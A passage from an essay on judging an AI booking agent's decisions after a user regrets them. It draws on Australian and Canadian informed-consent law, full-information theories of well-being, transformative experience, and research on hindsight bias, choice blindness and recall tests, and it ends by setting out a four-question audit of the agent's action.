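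Australian courts apply a *personal test*, which lawyers call subjective, and ask what this particular patient would have done if warned of the risk. In the High Court of Australia's *Rosenberg v Percival* (2001), a woman who developed a jaw joint disorder after surgery testified, "If there had been any risk I would not have had the surgery." The trial judge didn't believe her. The risk was very slight, and she had seriously needed the operation. She had also accepted the risks of a general anaesthetic, which she knew about from her work, and had asked no specific questions about risk. The High Court let his finding stand.

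Chief Justice Gleeson warned in that case about the "prism of hindsight". Once a risk has come true, people focus on it, even though there may have been no reason to single it out beforehand. Justice McHugh added that most people who suffer harm from a procedure and sue genuinely believe that they would have refused it. Removing the hope of a refund from a survey of AI users would therefore take away a reason to lie but would not make the answers accurate. Skene (2001) writes in *High Court warns of the 'retroscope' in informed consent cases* that what counts legally is what patients thought when they agreed to the treatment.

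The best evidence of what a patient would have chosen is usually what they did beforehand. The High Court of Australia contrasts Percival with the patient in an earlier case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, who had questioned her doctor incessantly before an operation on one eye. He didn't mention a remote risk to the other eye, and she went blind. The trial judge accepted that she would have refused the operation had she known, which her questions made easy to believe. An agent's log can preserve the same kind of evidence. If a user asked twice whether they could get their money back, there is much stronger evidence that they would have wanted the refundable ticket than if they first mentioned refunds after the loss.

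New South Wales law goes further in section 5D(3) of the *Civil Liability Act 2002 No 22* (2002). Courts there apply a subjective test of what the injured person would have done, considering all relevant circumstances. But they may not admit anything the person says after the harm about what they would have done, unless it goes against that person's interest.

This rule looks lopsided. In an exchange on an academic mailing list, Michael Jones pointed out that a patient who says "I would have gone ahead" loses the case, while one who says "I would have refused" can't use the statement and seems to be left with no evidence. Madden replied that the rule is not as bad as it might first seem. Patients can still rely on other evidence, such as their questions, their circumstances and how badly they needed the treatment.

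A complete ban would be excessive for an evaluator, because there is often no money at stake and the user may have had a reason that isn't in any log. But the asymmetry is still useful. When a user who would gain from complaining says "yes, I'd still have wanted it", that answer deserves more weight than a "no" from the same user.

*Wallace v Kam* shows that an evaluator also has to choose the right fact to ask about. An operation on a patient's lower back carried a risk of temporary nerve damage in the thighs, from lying face down for a long time, and a separate one-in-twenty risk of permanent paralysis. Only the nerve damage occurred. The trial judge found that the patient would have gone ahead if he had known about that risk. The patient argued that he would have refused if he had known about the risk of paralysis, and so would have avoided the nerve damage. The High Court of Australia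 held that the surgeon was not liable for the nerve damage even if that was true. It gave the example of a mountaineer whose doctor wrongly tells him that his knee is fit for a climb, and who is then injured by an avalanche, which has nothing to do with his knee.

Suppose an agent fails to mention that a flight lands after midnight, and the airline then loses the user's suitcase. The user would have refused the flight had they known the landing time, so they answer "no" when asked whether they would still have wanted it. But they regret the flight because of the suitcase, so the omission doesn't explain their regret. The agent should have mentioned the landing time, and its developers should fix that, even though courts can ignore a failure to warn that did no harm.

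### This user or a reasonable user?

The objective test is useful to an evaluator because it doesn't depend on the user's memory or mood, gives similar cases similar answers, and works when there is no record. American judges have to imagine what a prudent person would do, but a company with millions of users could run an experiment. It could mention the missing fact to a random half of the users who are about to make a similar booking, and count how many in each half still buy the ticket.

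People are entitled to unusual preferences, which the objective test can miss. *Canterbury v Spence* accepts that a patient may decide for any reason that appeals to him, but its test gives little weight to reasons a prudent person wouldn't share. If most travellers don't mind landing after midnight, the test implies that knowing the landing time would have made no difference, even to someone frightened of travelling home alone at night.

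The Supreme Court of Canada took a middle course in *Reibl v Hughes* (1980). In a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the court asked how a prudent person would weigh the risks, but included special considerations affecting the particular patient. The court said that this patient's expected full pension should count. It would still consider such circumstances objectively, so an unreasonable fear might not count.

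An agent works for one particular person, so the personal test is better for judging its actions, provided most of the evidence comes from before the action. In *Rosenberg v Percival*, Justice McHugh treated what a reasonable person would have done as almost always the most important factor in deciding whether to believe the patient, but not as conclusive. An evaluator can give the same weight to what a reasonable user would have wanted, and ask for more evidence the more unusual the claimed preference is. If there is no record from before the action, the Canadian version of the test is a sensible fallback.

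Australian law combines the two tests to determine what a doctor should have told a patient. According to *Medical Negligence, Causation and Liability for Non-disclosure of Risk* (2014), doctors must volunteer what a reasonable patient would consider important, and must also respond to the particular patient's circumstances, concerns and questions. By analogy, an agent should tell every user that a ticket is non-refundable, but it need mention a late landing only if it has reason to think this user would care.

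### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have used a similar counterfactual to explain what is good for a person. Getting what you want doesn't always benefit you. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. One solution is to say that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew the facts.

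Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed the best-known theories of this kind. Brandt's test, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, asks which desires would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly considered the relevant information. Rosati (1995) notes in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that Brandt requires only available information. Railton's theory requires full information, and Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, while contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

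Railton's version separates what fully informed people would want for themselves from what they would want for someone without that knowledge. A person who already knows everything in travel guides might have no use for them, but would still want an ordinary traveller to read one. An evaluator can apply this by asking what the user would have wanted for their earlier self, with the budget and plans they had at the time.

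For judging an agent, though, Brandt's limit on information is more useful. A fully informed adviser would know whether the trip was going to happen, so they would never buy insurance that didn't pay out. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that tying a person's good to the science of their day makes it implausibly relative. This objection is persuasive about a person's good, because a medicine that harms you is bad for you even if nobody knows it yet. But whether somebody chose well depends on what they could have known. The theories disagree partly because they are accounts of what is good for someone, while an evaluator also wants to know whether the agent did its job.

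Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable because the informed self would need to know what each life is like from the inside to compare them properly. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs the argument, an informed self that hasn't lived the lives lacks some of the information. If it lives them one after another, its memories of the earlier lives change how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it may reach conflicting judgments with no obvious way to combine them. The post replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes mistakes, and that an imperfect one might be good enough. That reply seems more convincing for a choice between air fares than for a choice between careers.

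In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two objections from Rosati. The first is that the informed self might not care about the same things as the real person. For example, understanding how your bluntness hurts your friends may take empathy that you don't have, and you may not care what a more empathetic version of you would want. Rosati also doubts that a single adviser could fully appreciate very different lives and still have enough personality left to prefer one of them. Norlin points out that both objections concern people who know everything about their options, and that they might not apply to a theory that requires only what a person is capable of knowing.

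Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues for a modest view of this sort. He distinguishes people's actual preferences from *informed preferences*, which they can form with accurate information and careful judgment, and *ideal preferences*, which they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. He thinks the objections defeat the ideal version but not the informed one, and that how much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice.

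In practice, this means asking about one or two named facts. A user asked what they would have wanted "had you known everything you know now" has to speak for somebody rather different from the person who made the booking. Shemmer argues that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. The evaluator could therefore ask about a message: "Suppose the agent had told you, before paying, that your calendar shows another appointment that day. What would you have said?" Users can imagine a message more easily than a different state of mind, and the agent might really have sent one.

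### Experiences that nobody can know in advance

Some information can't be conveyed in a message. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) describes experiences that teach you something you could learn in no other way and also change what you care about. Paul's examples include having a child, joining the military, emigrating and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Minor knowledge can also require experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of durian, a fruit whose taste you can't learn from other people's descriptions. Trying a new fruit usually isn't transformative, though, because it rarely changes what a person wants from life.

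Suppose a user tells an agent to accept a job offer in another country, moves there, and regrets it a year later. Asking what they would have wanted had they known what living there would be like assumes knowledge that, on Paul's view, they could not have had without going. They also can't easily imagine combining that knowledge with their old preferences, because the same year abroad gave them the knowledge and changed their preferences. Their answers for both hypothetical cells of the grid are therefore mostly guesswork.

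Many philosophers think that Paul overstates the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a new experience often resembles familiar ones enough for us to estimate how desirable it would be. They also imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe. You can sensibly decide to look because you know that the experience will be good, even though you don't know what it will be like.

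Paul replies to Harman that if caring for a sibling really taught her what parenthood is like, becoming a parent was no longer transformative for her. So the same experience can be transformative for one person and not for another. An evaluator would therefore want to know whether the user had lived abroad before.

Drawing on the mystery box, the evaluator can ask a question that the user can answer, about other people's reports rather than what life abroad is like: "Had you known that half of the people who made this move went home within two years, would you still have accepted?" The agent could have looked up and shared such a figure. But Moss, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, warns that you can use it to judge your own chances only if you know that you aren't an exception. For example, most of those who went home may not have spoken the language, while this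 user does. If the user can't say how the figure would have applied to them, the evaluator should leave both hypothetical cells blank.

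## Why people misremember what they knew and wanted, and how to correct for it

A month after losing the fare, the user in version A might say, "I had a feeling that meeting would move." If that is true, the user knew about a risk and could have mentioned it to the agent. If it isn't, the news about the meeting has changed what the user remembers expecting, and an evaluator who believes them may look for a warning that never existed. Users may also answer the counterfactual question wrongly, because it asks them to start from what they knew and wanted when the agent acted, and they may misremember both.

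### Memory for what one knew

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was or how well you had predicted it. It differs from outcome bias, which affects how people rate the decision. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the experiments that started research on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Some students' descriptions ended with an extra sentence that said one of the four had happened, whether or not it really had. On average, students without that sentence gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely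 when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. The counterfactual question about "the facts you had then" requires the same thing. Knowing the outcome still raised the students' estimates by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how other students, who hadn't known the outcome, had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure is reliably lower than 10.8. Telling people to ignore what they know therefore achieves little, whether they are estimating their own answers or other people's.

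These students had no predictions of their own to remember, but Fischhoff also summarises a study of people who did. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. Likewise, a user who thought there was a 10% chance that their meeting would move could later remember having been rather worried about it.

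Fischhoff adds that hindsight bias can cause regret. People who believe they saw trouble coming will blame themselves for not acting on it. When an agent made the decision, the user may instead blame the agent for ignoring a risk that seems obvious only in hindsight.

The bias is common but not very large. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. That would put a typical person who knows the outcome above about 65% of those who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) had analysed 122 studies and called the effect small. Its correlation of 0.17 equals about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses roughly agree. The 2004 analysis found larger effects for trivia questions than for real events, and for neutral outcomes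 than for good or bad ones. The bias may therefore be weaker than average when users look back on a booking that cost them money. Studies that tried to reduce the bias found effects as large as other studies did.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and a fairly large effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12. The other has a similar title and an almost identical summary, so it may be the same study. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the exact figure of 9.2 points, but the evidence for hindsight bias doesn't depend on this one experiment.

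Some people may be more prone to hindsight bias than others. *Hindsight bias in depression* reports two experiments in which people imagined everyday situations that ended well or badly. When the ending was bad, those with more symptoms of depression remembered having had gloomier expectations. Seda and colleagues found no link between hindsight bias and depression, but they used neutral outcomes and didn't test memory. If the link is real, correcting everyone's recollections by the same amount would overcorrect some users and undercorrect others.

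People also forget things they were clearly told. *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery* tested what 414 patients remembered of what they had been told before agreeing to surgery. While 94.2% fully recalled their diagnosis, only 55.6% fully recalled the possible complications, 36.2% recalled them in part and 8.2% not at all. Among the patients' relatives, 58.5% fully recalled the complications. In a trial that *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* reviews, patients who had signed a form written for their operation remembered an average of only 1.43 risks, compared with 0.67 for those who had signed a general one. Other studies in the review found no benefit from the specific form.

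Hindsight bias makes people think they knew more than they did, and forgetting makes them think they knew less. A user may wrongly say "I could see that meeting was going to move", which makes a new fact look like one they already knew. The same user may wrongly say "nobody told me the ticket was non-refundable", which makes a fact they were told look new and can make the agent look guilty of hiding it. But forgetting a fact doesn't always lead people to believe they were never told it. A patient who can't name a risk, for example, may simply not remember whether anyone mentioned it. When asking users what the agent told them, it's therefore worth offering "I don't remember" as an answer alongside "yes" and "no".

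### Memory for what one believed and wanted

People's memories of their past opinions tend to drift towards their current ones. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) summarises the classic experiment, by Goethals and Reckman (1973). High school students gave their views on bussing, the American policy of transporting pupils to other schools to integrate the schools racially. They then discussed it in small groups of students who agreed with one another. Each group also included someone working for the researchers, who argued forcefully for the other side. The students' views shifted towards that person's. When they tried to recall their original views, their answers were closer to what they now thought than to what they had first said.

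Wolfe and Williams ran a similar study of a factual belief, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Students rated their belief on a nine-point scale at the start of a semester, and the researchers invited those with clear views on either side. In the first experiment, 128 students came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later and read an article of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. They then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. A second experiment with 117 students used much the same procedure. In the table, 1 means complete confidence in the side the student started on and 5 means unsure.

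| | First answer | Answer after reading | First answer as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, article opposed the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, article supported it | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, article opposed the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, article supported it | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students' opinions shifted by about 1.8 points after they read an opposing article, and their memory of their original opinions shifted by about 1.35 points, three-quarters as much. The proportion was the same in the second experiment. So a student whose opinion had changed a good deal would report that it had hardly changed.

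Part of this error is a statistical artefact. The researchers picked students with strong views, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Students who read a supporting article also remembered their answers as too mild, by 0.42 points in both experiments, which gives a rough estimate of this effect. Subtracting it leaves an error of about 0.9 points for those who read an opposing article, which is still large on this scale. In both experiments, how well students remembered the article was unrelated to how well they remembered their earlier belief.

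Wolfe and Williams explain such errors with a theory that Ross published in 1989. According to Ross, people infer an old opinion more than they retrieve it. They start from what they think now, then apply an assumption about whether people like them change on such matters. The students in the bussing experiment presumably assumed that their views were stable, so they mistook their new view for the old one.

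The theory also implies that people can misremember in the other direction. If the user in version B believes that their values have always been the same, they may say that they never really liked flying and blame the agent for booking a flight at all, which makes a change of preferences look like a flaw in the action. If they instead see giving up flying as a major change in their values, they may exaggerate how much they used to like it. The evaluator would then correctly conclude that their preferences changed, but overestimate how much.

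### Accepting a false account of one's own answers

If people work out their past opinions from clues, a false clue should mislead them. Psychologists have tested this by secretly altering people's answers and handing them back. Many people don't notice the change and give reasons for an answer they never gave, which is called *choice blindness*.

In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants then read 20 statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses," and marked on a line how far they agreed with each. While they were busy with something else, an experimenter used removable stickers to change three of their answers. Another experimenter then discussed the answers with them, after which they filled in a second questionnaire about the film.

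The researchers excluded eight participants who suspected that someone had tampered with their answers. The other 46 corrected 61% of the altered answers, usually supposing that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line, and accepted the other 39% as their own. When they had accepted a false answer, their answer on the second questionnaire differed from their original one 70% of the time, nearly always in the direction of the false one. When nobody had altered their answer, it changed 19% of the time.

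The gap between 70% and 19% probably overstates the effect of the false answers. Participants were probably most likely to accept a false answer when their memory of the film was hazy, and hazy memories are the ones that change anyway. The second questionnaire also came right after the discussion, so some people may have repeated what they had just defended in order to seem consistent. But even when participants corrected a false answer, 64% of the corrections were closer to it than the original answer had been, and only 17% matched the original exactly. Imprecision could explain some of that too, because someone trying to repeat a mark near the end of a line has more room to miss on one side.

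The effect extends to values. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A trick clipboard then reversed the meaning of two of them. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of emails should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed. When participants read their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many argued for it coherently. People missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen the very end of the scale.

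Results in other settings are weaker. Stille and colleagues describe a study in which people accepted only about 10% of false answers about their own past misbehaviour. In another study they describe, false feedback about whom people had picked from a line-up had no effect a day later. A person's reasons for wanting a cheap ticket are probably easier to distort than their memory of breaking a rule, but nobody seems to have tested this with bookings.

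*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people who did creative work with an AI became worse at recalling whether an idea or text had come from them or from the AI. They remembered best when they had done everything themselves, and worst when the work was part human and part AI. They were also overconfident in their memory.

The user and the agent often both contribute to a booking. For example, the user asks for a cheap flight, the agent suggests a 180-euro ticket, and the user says "fine". A month later, the user might sincerely remember that the agent picked the ticket alone, or that they asked for that specific ticket. The log should therefore show who proposed each step and who approved it.

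### The then-test and the recall test

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they measure whether a treatment helped. They usually ask patients to rate their health before and after, and take the difference. But a patient's standards may change in the meantime. Someone who has been through a very painful recovery may give the same everyday ache a lower pain rating than before, so the ratings would show an improvement the patient never felt.

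Researchers call such changes *response shift*. In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026) distinguish three kinds. Patients may use the numbers on a rating scale differently, care about different things, or come to mean something else by a phrase such as "quality of life". All three make health harder for medical researchers to measure. But an evaluator looking for changed preferences wants to detect changes in what someone cares about, and to remove only the other two.

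Researchers often look for response shift with a *then-test*, in which they ask people afterwards to rate their earlier situation again by their present standards. That rating and the rating of their current situation should then use the same standards, but people may not remember their earlier situation. To try to measure this, researchers use a *recall test*, in which they ask people what answer they gave at the time and compare the reply with the recorded answer.

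McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, explain both tests with an invented patient, Bill, who sees his doctor six months after prostate surgery. Bill rates his current health at 5 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Looking back, he now rates his health before the operation at 9, because "I wasn't this bad". He thinks he rated it 6 at the time. The doctor's file shows he rated it 3, and the notes remind him that he had been very anxious.

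| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional change | Rating now minus recorded rating: 5 − 3 | +2 |
| Change as Bill sees it | Rating now minus then-test: 5 − 9 | −4 |
| Memory error | Recall test minus recorded rating: 6 − 3 | +3 |
| Corrected change | Change as Bill sees it plus memory error: −4 + 3 | −1 |

So Bill's health improved by two points, worsened by four or worsened by one, depending on the method. When Bill tries to repeat his old answer, he overshoots by 3, so McPhail and Haines assume that his then-test answer is also 3 too high. Lowering it from 9 to 6 gives the corrected change of −1.

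McPhail and Haines tried the method on 101 older patients in a Brisbane hospital, whose median stay was 38 days. The patients answered a standard health questionnaire soon after they arrived. Just before leaving, they filled it in three more times, first for their present health, next as a then-test and last as a recall test. On the questionnaire's scale, 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as death, and the researchers counted a difference of more than 0.081 as meaningful. The conventional change and the change as the patient saw it differed meaningfully for 83.2% of patients before the correction and 7.9% after it. McPhail and Haines concluded that faulty memory, more than changed standards, explained most of the disagreement.

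### Why the close agreement proves little

The fall from 83.2% to 7.9% looks like strong support for the correction, but the arithmetic almost guarantees it. Written out in full, the corrected change is

(now − then-test) + (recall − record).

The conventional change is (now − record). Subtracting one from the other removes both the rating now and the record, and leaves only

recall − then-test.

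The 7.9% is therefore the share of patients whose answers on the recall test and the then-test differed by more than 0.081, whether or not they remembered their first answers correctly. If someone replaced every patient's original score with a random number, the same eight of the 101 patients would still be counted.

Most patients gave nearly the same answers on both tests. The averages were 0.215 on the then-test and 0.231 on the recall test, while the true average on arrival had been 0.368. One explanation is that the patients' standards hadn't changed, so both answers came from the same faulty memory. If so, the correction works. But the patients may also have missed the difference between the two questions, or simply repeated themselves. They took the recall test straight after the then-test, and it was their third questionnaire of the session.

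Suppose Bill grows tired of the doctor's questions and answers 9 again on the recall test. His memory error becomes 9 − 3 = 6 and his corrected change becomes −4 + 6 = 2, the same as the conventional figure. The corrected and conventional figures will match for anyone who repeats their answer this way, even if their standards have changed completely.

Interviews suggest that people sometimes answer this way. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud while they answered seven questions before radiotherapy and again at the end of it, when they also answered a then-test. One 78-year-old man explained his then-test rating by saying, "So I'll stick with the '5' I've just chosen."

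The then-test works only if patients look back at the right period and remember it accurately. The researchers could compare 162 then-test answers with the originals, and 102 of them referred to a different period, described the patient's condition differently, or both. One woman had said before treatment that she worried "very much", thinking of the time before her diagnosis. On the then-test she said "a little", thinking of the weeks after the diagnosis. The interviewers had tried to prevent this by reminding patients of the day of the first interview and giving them time to think back.

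The then-test is also supposed to make people judge past and present by the same standards, but the researchers found that patients' standards of comparison differed more often between the two sets of answers they gave on the same day (83 cases) than between the answers they gave before and after treatment (70 cases). The study is small and its coding was strict. Some patients had ignored the instructions about which period to consider when they first answered, so an accurate memory could still count as a mismatch. Still, the study shows that a then-test answer may not be about what the researcher meant to ask about.

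Marmura and colleagues used the then-test on patients having knee ligament surgery. They enrolled 171, of whom 158 answered again after a year and 146 after two. On nearly every scale, patients remembered their knees as worse than they had said at the time, by averages of 3 to 18 points out of 100. Ratings of symptoms such as stiffness and swelling shifted most. That would fit Ross's theory, since people who expect surgery to help, and whose symptoms have gone, may infer that their symptoms must have been bad before it.

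The researchers call these differences response shift, but acknowledge that the figures probably include some memory error and that no valid method exists for separating the two. They also tried to predict who would shift by asking patients about job changes, bereavements and ways of coping, but none of these reliably predicted the size of the shift. Asking users about recent life events probably wouldn't help a developer correct for it either.

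An earlier interview study by the same team suggests that changed standards do matter. Patients recalled their old scores and then saw the real ones. They talked about how injury and recovery had changed what they compared themselves with, rather than complaining of poor memory or accepting the old scores as the truth. Marmura and colleagues take this as evidence against memory error as the main cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because patients who see an unexpected score may come up with an explanation on the spot, just as the people in the park gave sensible reasons for opinions they had never expressed.

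### A procedure for AI users

An evaluator who has a record doesn't need McPhail and Haines's corrected figure, but the recall test is still useful because it shows how far a particular user's memory has drifted. Suppose a user booking a flight rates the importance of a refund at 3 out of 10. After losing the fare, they rate it at 8 and remember having said 7. An evaluator relying on that memory would conclude that the user's preferences had barely changed and that the agent had bought a non-refundable ticket for someone who cared a lot about refunds. The recorded rating of 3 shows that the agent did what the user wanted at the time.

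The move from 3 to 8 may still be partly because the user now uses the scale differently, since losing 180 euros can change someone's sense of what an "8" feels like. A concrete choice is less open to reinterpretation, so if the record shows that the user refused to pay 80 euros more for a refundable ticket, it's better to ask about that choice.

The evaluator could then proceed in four steps:

1. Ask what the user remembers, before they see the log: "When you booked, we asked whether you would pay 80 euros more for a ticket you could return. What did you say?" Ask in the same way whether they knew that the ticket was non-refundable and how likely they thought the trip was to fall through.
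2. Show the record from before the booking, with the date and the user's own words.
3. Ask whether the record looks right and note any objection.
4. Ask the counterfactual question, with the details from the record filled in: "You said no to paying 80 euros more. Suppose you had also known that your employer moves about one meeting in ten. Would you still have wanted this ticket?"

Users need to recall what they knew and wanted before they see the record, because afterward they can only repeat it. They should also do this before answering any question about what they want today. Wolfe and Williams's students stated their current belief just before they tried to remember their old one, which may have made the two answers more similar. Asking users how sure they are of their memory is of little use, given how overconfident people were in *The AI Memory Gap*.

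If the user's recollection matches the record, the evaluator can put more trust in what they say about things nobody wrote down, such as whether they minded landing after midnight. If their recollection has drifted towards their present view, the evaluator should expect them to underestimate how much they have changed, and should rely on the record to establish what they used to want. If the user disputes the record, either the user or the record could be wrong, so the evaluator should check the record against other evidence, such as the original messages or the airline's receipt, before assuming that the user has misremembered.

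This procedure leaves out the then-test because users who take it alongside the recall test may repeat their first answer. A developer who wants to know whether users' standards have changed could give the recall test to a random half of them and the then-test to the other half. A difference between the two averages would suggest that standards had shifted, at least among users who understood the question, but it would not show whether any particular user's standards had changed.

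When there's no record of what a user used to want, knowing which way memory usually errs can help. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. So if a user who has given up flying says "I was perfectly happy to fly back then", the statement goes against that tendency and deserves some weight. "I never liked flying" deserves less, because the user might say it whether or not it was true. This method is less reliable for people who make much of having changed, because they may exaggerate the difference.

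Asking early also helps. Marmura and colleagues cite a trial with more than 300 knee patients in which scores from before surgery agreed closely with those from two weeks later, and they think response shift is less of a concern over such short periods. But the people in the Nixon study began misremembering within weeks or months, so even an early survey can't replace a record.

### What showing the record can distort

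The greatest danger is a wrong record. Agents often keep summaries of what a user likes, and some of these are guesses. If the log contains "price matters most to this user" because the agent inferred it from one earlier purchase, the user may accept the statement as their own and even defend it, as people did with the reversed moral opinions. The agent's mistake would then look like a correct reading of the user's wishes that the user had confirmed.

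The evaluator should show the user what they actually wrote or chose, without the agent's interpretation. If the record contains only an inferred preference, the evaluator should label it as a guess. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log after the action, because its own conduct is under review. Asking users whether the record looks right lets them object, but it won't catch every error. Stille and colleagues' participants had a similar chance to object and still accepted 39% of the false answers.

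An accurate record can mislead if the evaluator shows only part of it. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An evaluator who knows that the meeting moved will similarly tend to pick out the lines of the log about meetings. A passing remark by the user can then look like a clear warning. A fixed summary avoids this if the developer chose its format before anyone knew the outcome.

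Users may also feel bound by what they once said. Someone who sees that they wrote "cheapest, please" may drop a legitimate complaint about the arrival time because the record doesn't mention it. The evaluator can tell users that the record is incomplete before showing it, then ask what is missing.

Asking users what they remember before showing them the record carries a similar but smaller risk. A user who has just said "I told it I wanted a refundable ticket" may stick to that claim even if the record contradicts it, to avoid looking foolish. To find out how much this matters, a developer could skip the recall question for a random group of users and compare their counterfactual answers with everyone else's.

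Records can't remove hindsight, however. Even if a record shows that the user once put the chance of cancellation at 10%, the user still knows that the trip fell through when they answer the counterfactual question. Fischhoff's students couldn't set an outcome aside even when that was their whole task. Users surveyed before their trip don't yet know the outcome, so if the survey describes the one-in-ten risk in the same words, their answers will show how users judge the ticket without hindsight.

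## Judging the action by what the AI could have known

A user's answers can show what they wanted and what would have changed their mind, but not whether the agent did its job. For that, the evaluator has to examine the action itself, using only what the agent knew or could have found out when it acted. The audit consists of four questions, in this order:

1. Did the user permit the action?
2. Did the action fit the priorities the user had stated?
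3. Was it a sound choice on the information the agent held?
4. Did the agent look far enough, and ask the user when it should have, before acting?

A "no" to any of these questions means the action was flawed. The question about permission comes first because even an excellent purchase is a flaw if the user had ruled it out. The question about looking further comes last because an evaluator can't say what information was missing until they know what the agent had. Finishing the list is useful even after a "no", since each kind of flaw needs a different repair.

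### Auditing the flight booking

The user had allowed the agent to spend up to 200 euros without asking, so it had permission to buy the 180-euro ticket. The purchase also fitted the user's priorities, which put a low price first and included no objection to flying. It was a sound choice if the chance of cancelling looked lower than about 31%, the break-even point. The table shows how much the choice matters above and below that point.

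| Chance that the trip falls through | Non-refundable ticket | Refundable ticket, on average | Cheaper on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 260 × 0.9 = 234 | Non-refundable, by 54 euros |
| About 31% | 180 | 260 × 0.69 = about 180 | Neither |
| 60% | 180 | 260 × 0.4 = 104 | Refundable, by 76 euros |

In versions A and B, the agent put the chance at 10% and had no reason to think it was higher, so buying the cheap ticket was sound, even though both users lost the fare. The estimate didn't need to be precise, because the refundable ticket would have been the better buy only if the true chance were more than three times as high.

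In version C, the calendar showed another commitment at the same time. Suppose this made it 60% likely that the user wouldn't travel. The refundable ticket would then have cost 104 euros on average, so even a user who cared only about price should have preferred it. But the agent had no permission to spend 260 euros, so it should have told the user about the clash and asked what to do. The user might have waited to buy a ticket until they knew whether they could go.

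A reviewer can use the agent's log to find where version C fails the audit. If the agent opened the calendar, saw the clash and paid anyway, it chose badly given what it knew and needs to get better at weighing risks. If it never opened the calendar, its choice was sound given a 10% estimate, but it should have looked and needs to start checking calendars.

### Who could have known

When a user says "I didn't know that", the evaluator should ask who else didn't know it.

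| Who lacked the fact when the agent paid | Example | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | The agent read that the ticket was non-refundable and didn't say so | Flawed, if the fact could have mattered to this user |
| The user and the agent | The clash was in a linked calendar that the agent never opened | Flawed, if the agent should have looked or asked |
| Everyone | The employer decided a week later to move the meeting | Not at fault for failing to know it |

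The agent is fully excused for not taking a fact into account only if nobody it could have consulted knew that fact at the time. For example, if a manager had secretly decided to move the meeting, the agent could not have found out, just as it could not have if the manager hadn't decided yet.

Even then, the agent has to allow for the risk. If it knows that an employer moves half of its meetings, it can see that a non-refundable ticket is a bad idea, even though it can't predict which meetings will move.

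Sometimes the user knew the fact and the agent didn't. For example, the user may have known about a dentist's appointment but never put it in the calendar. Their regret then doesn't come from new facts, and the agent is at fault only if it should have asked whether they were free.

### How far the agent should have looked

After a loss, hindsight bias can make almost any check the agent skipped seem obvious. One safeguard is to estimate the check's value using only the information available before the result was known.

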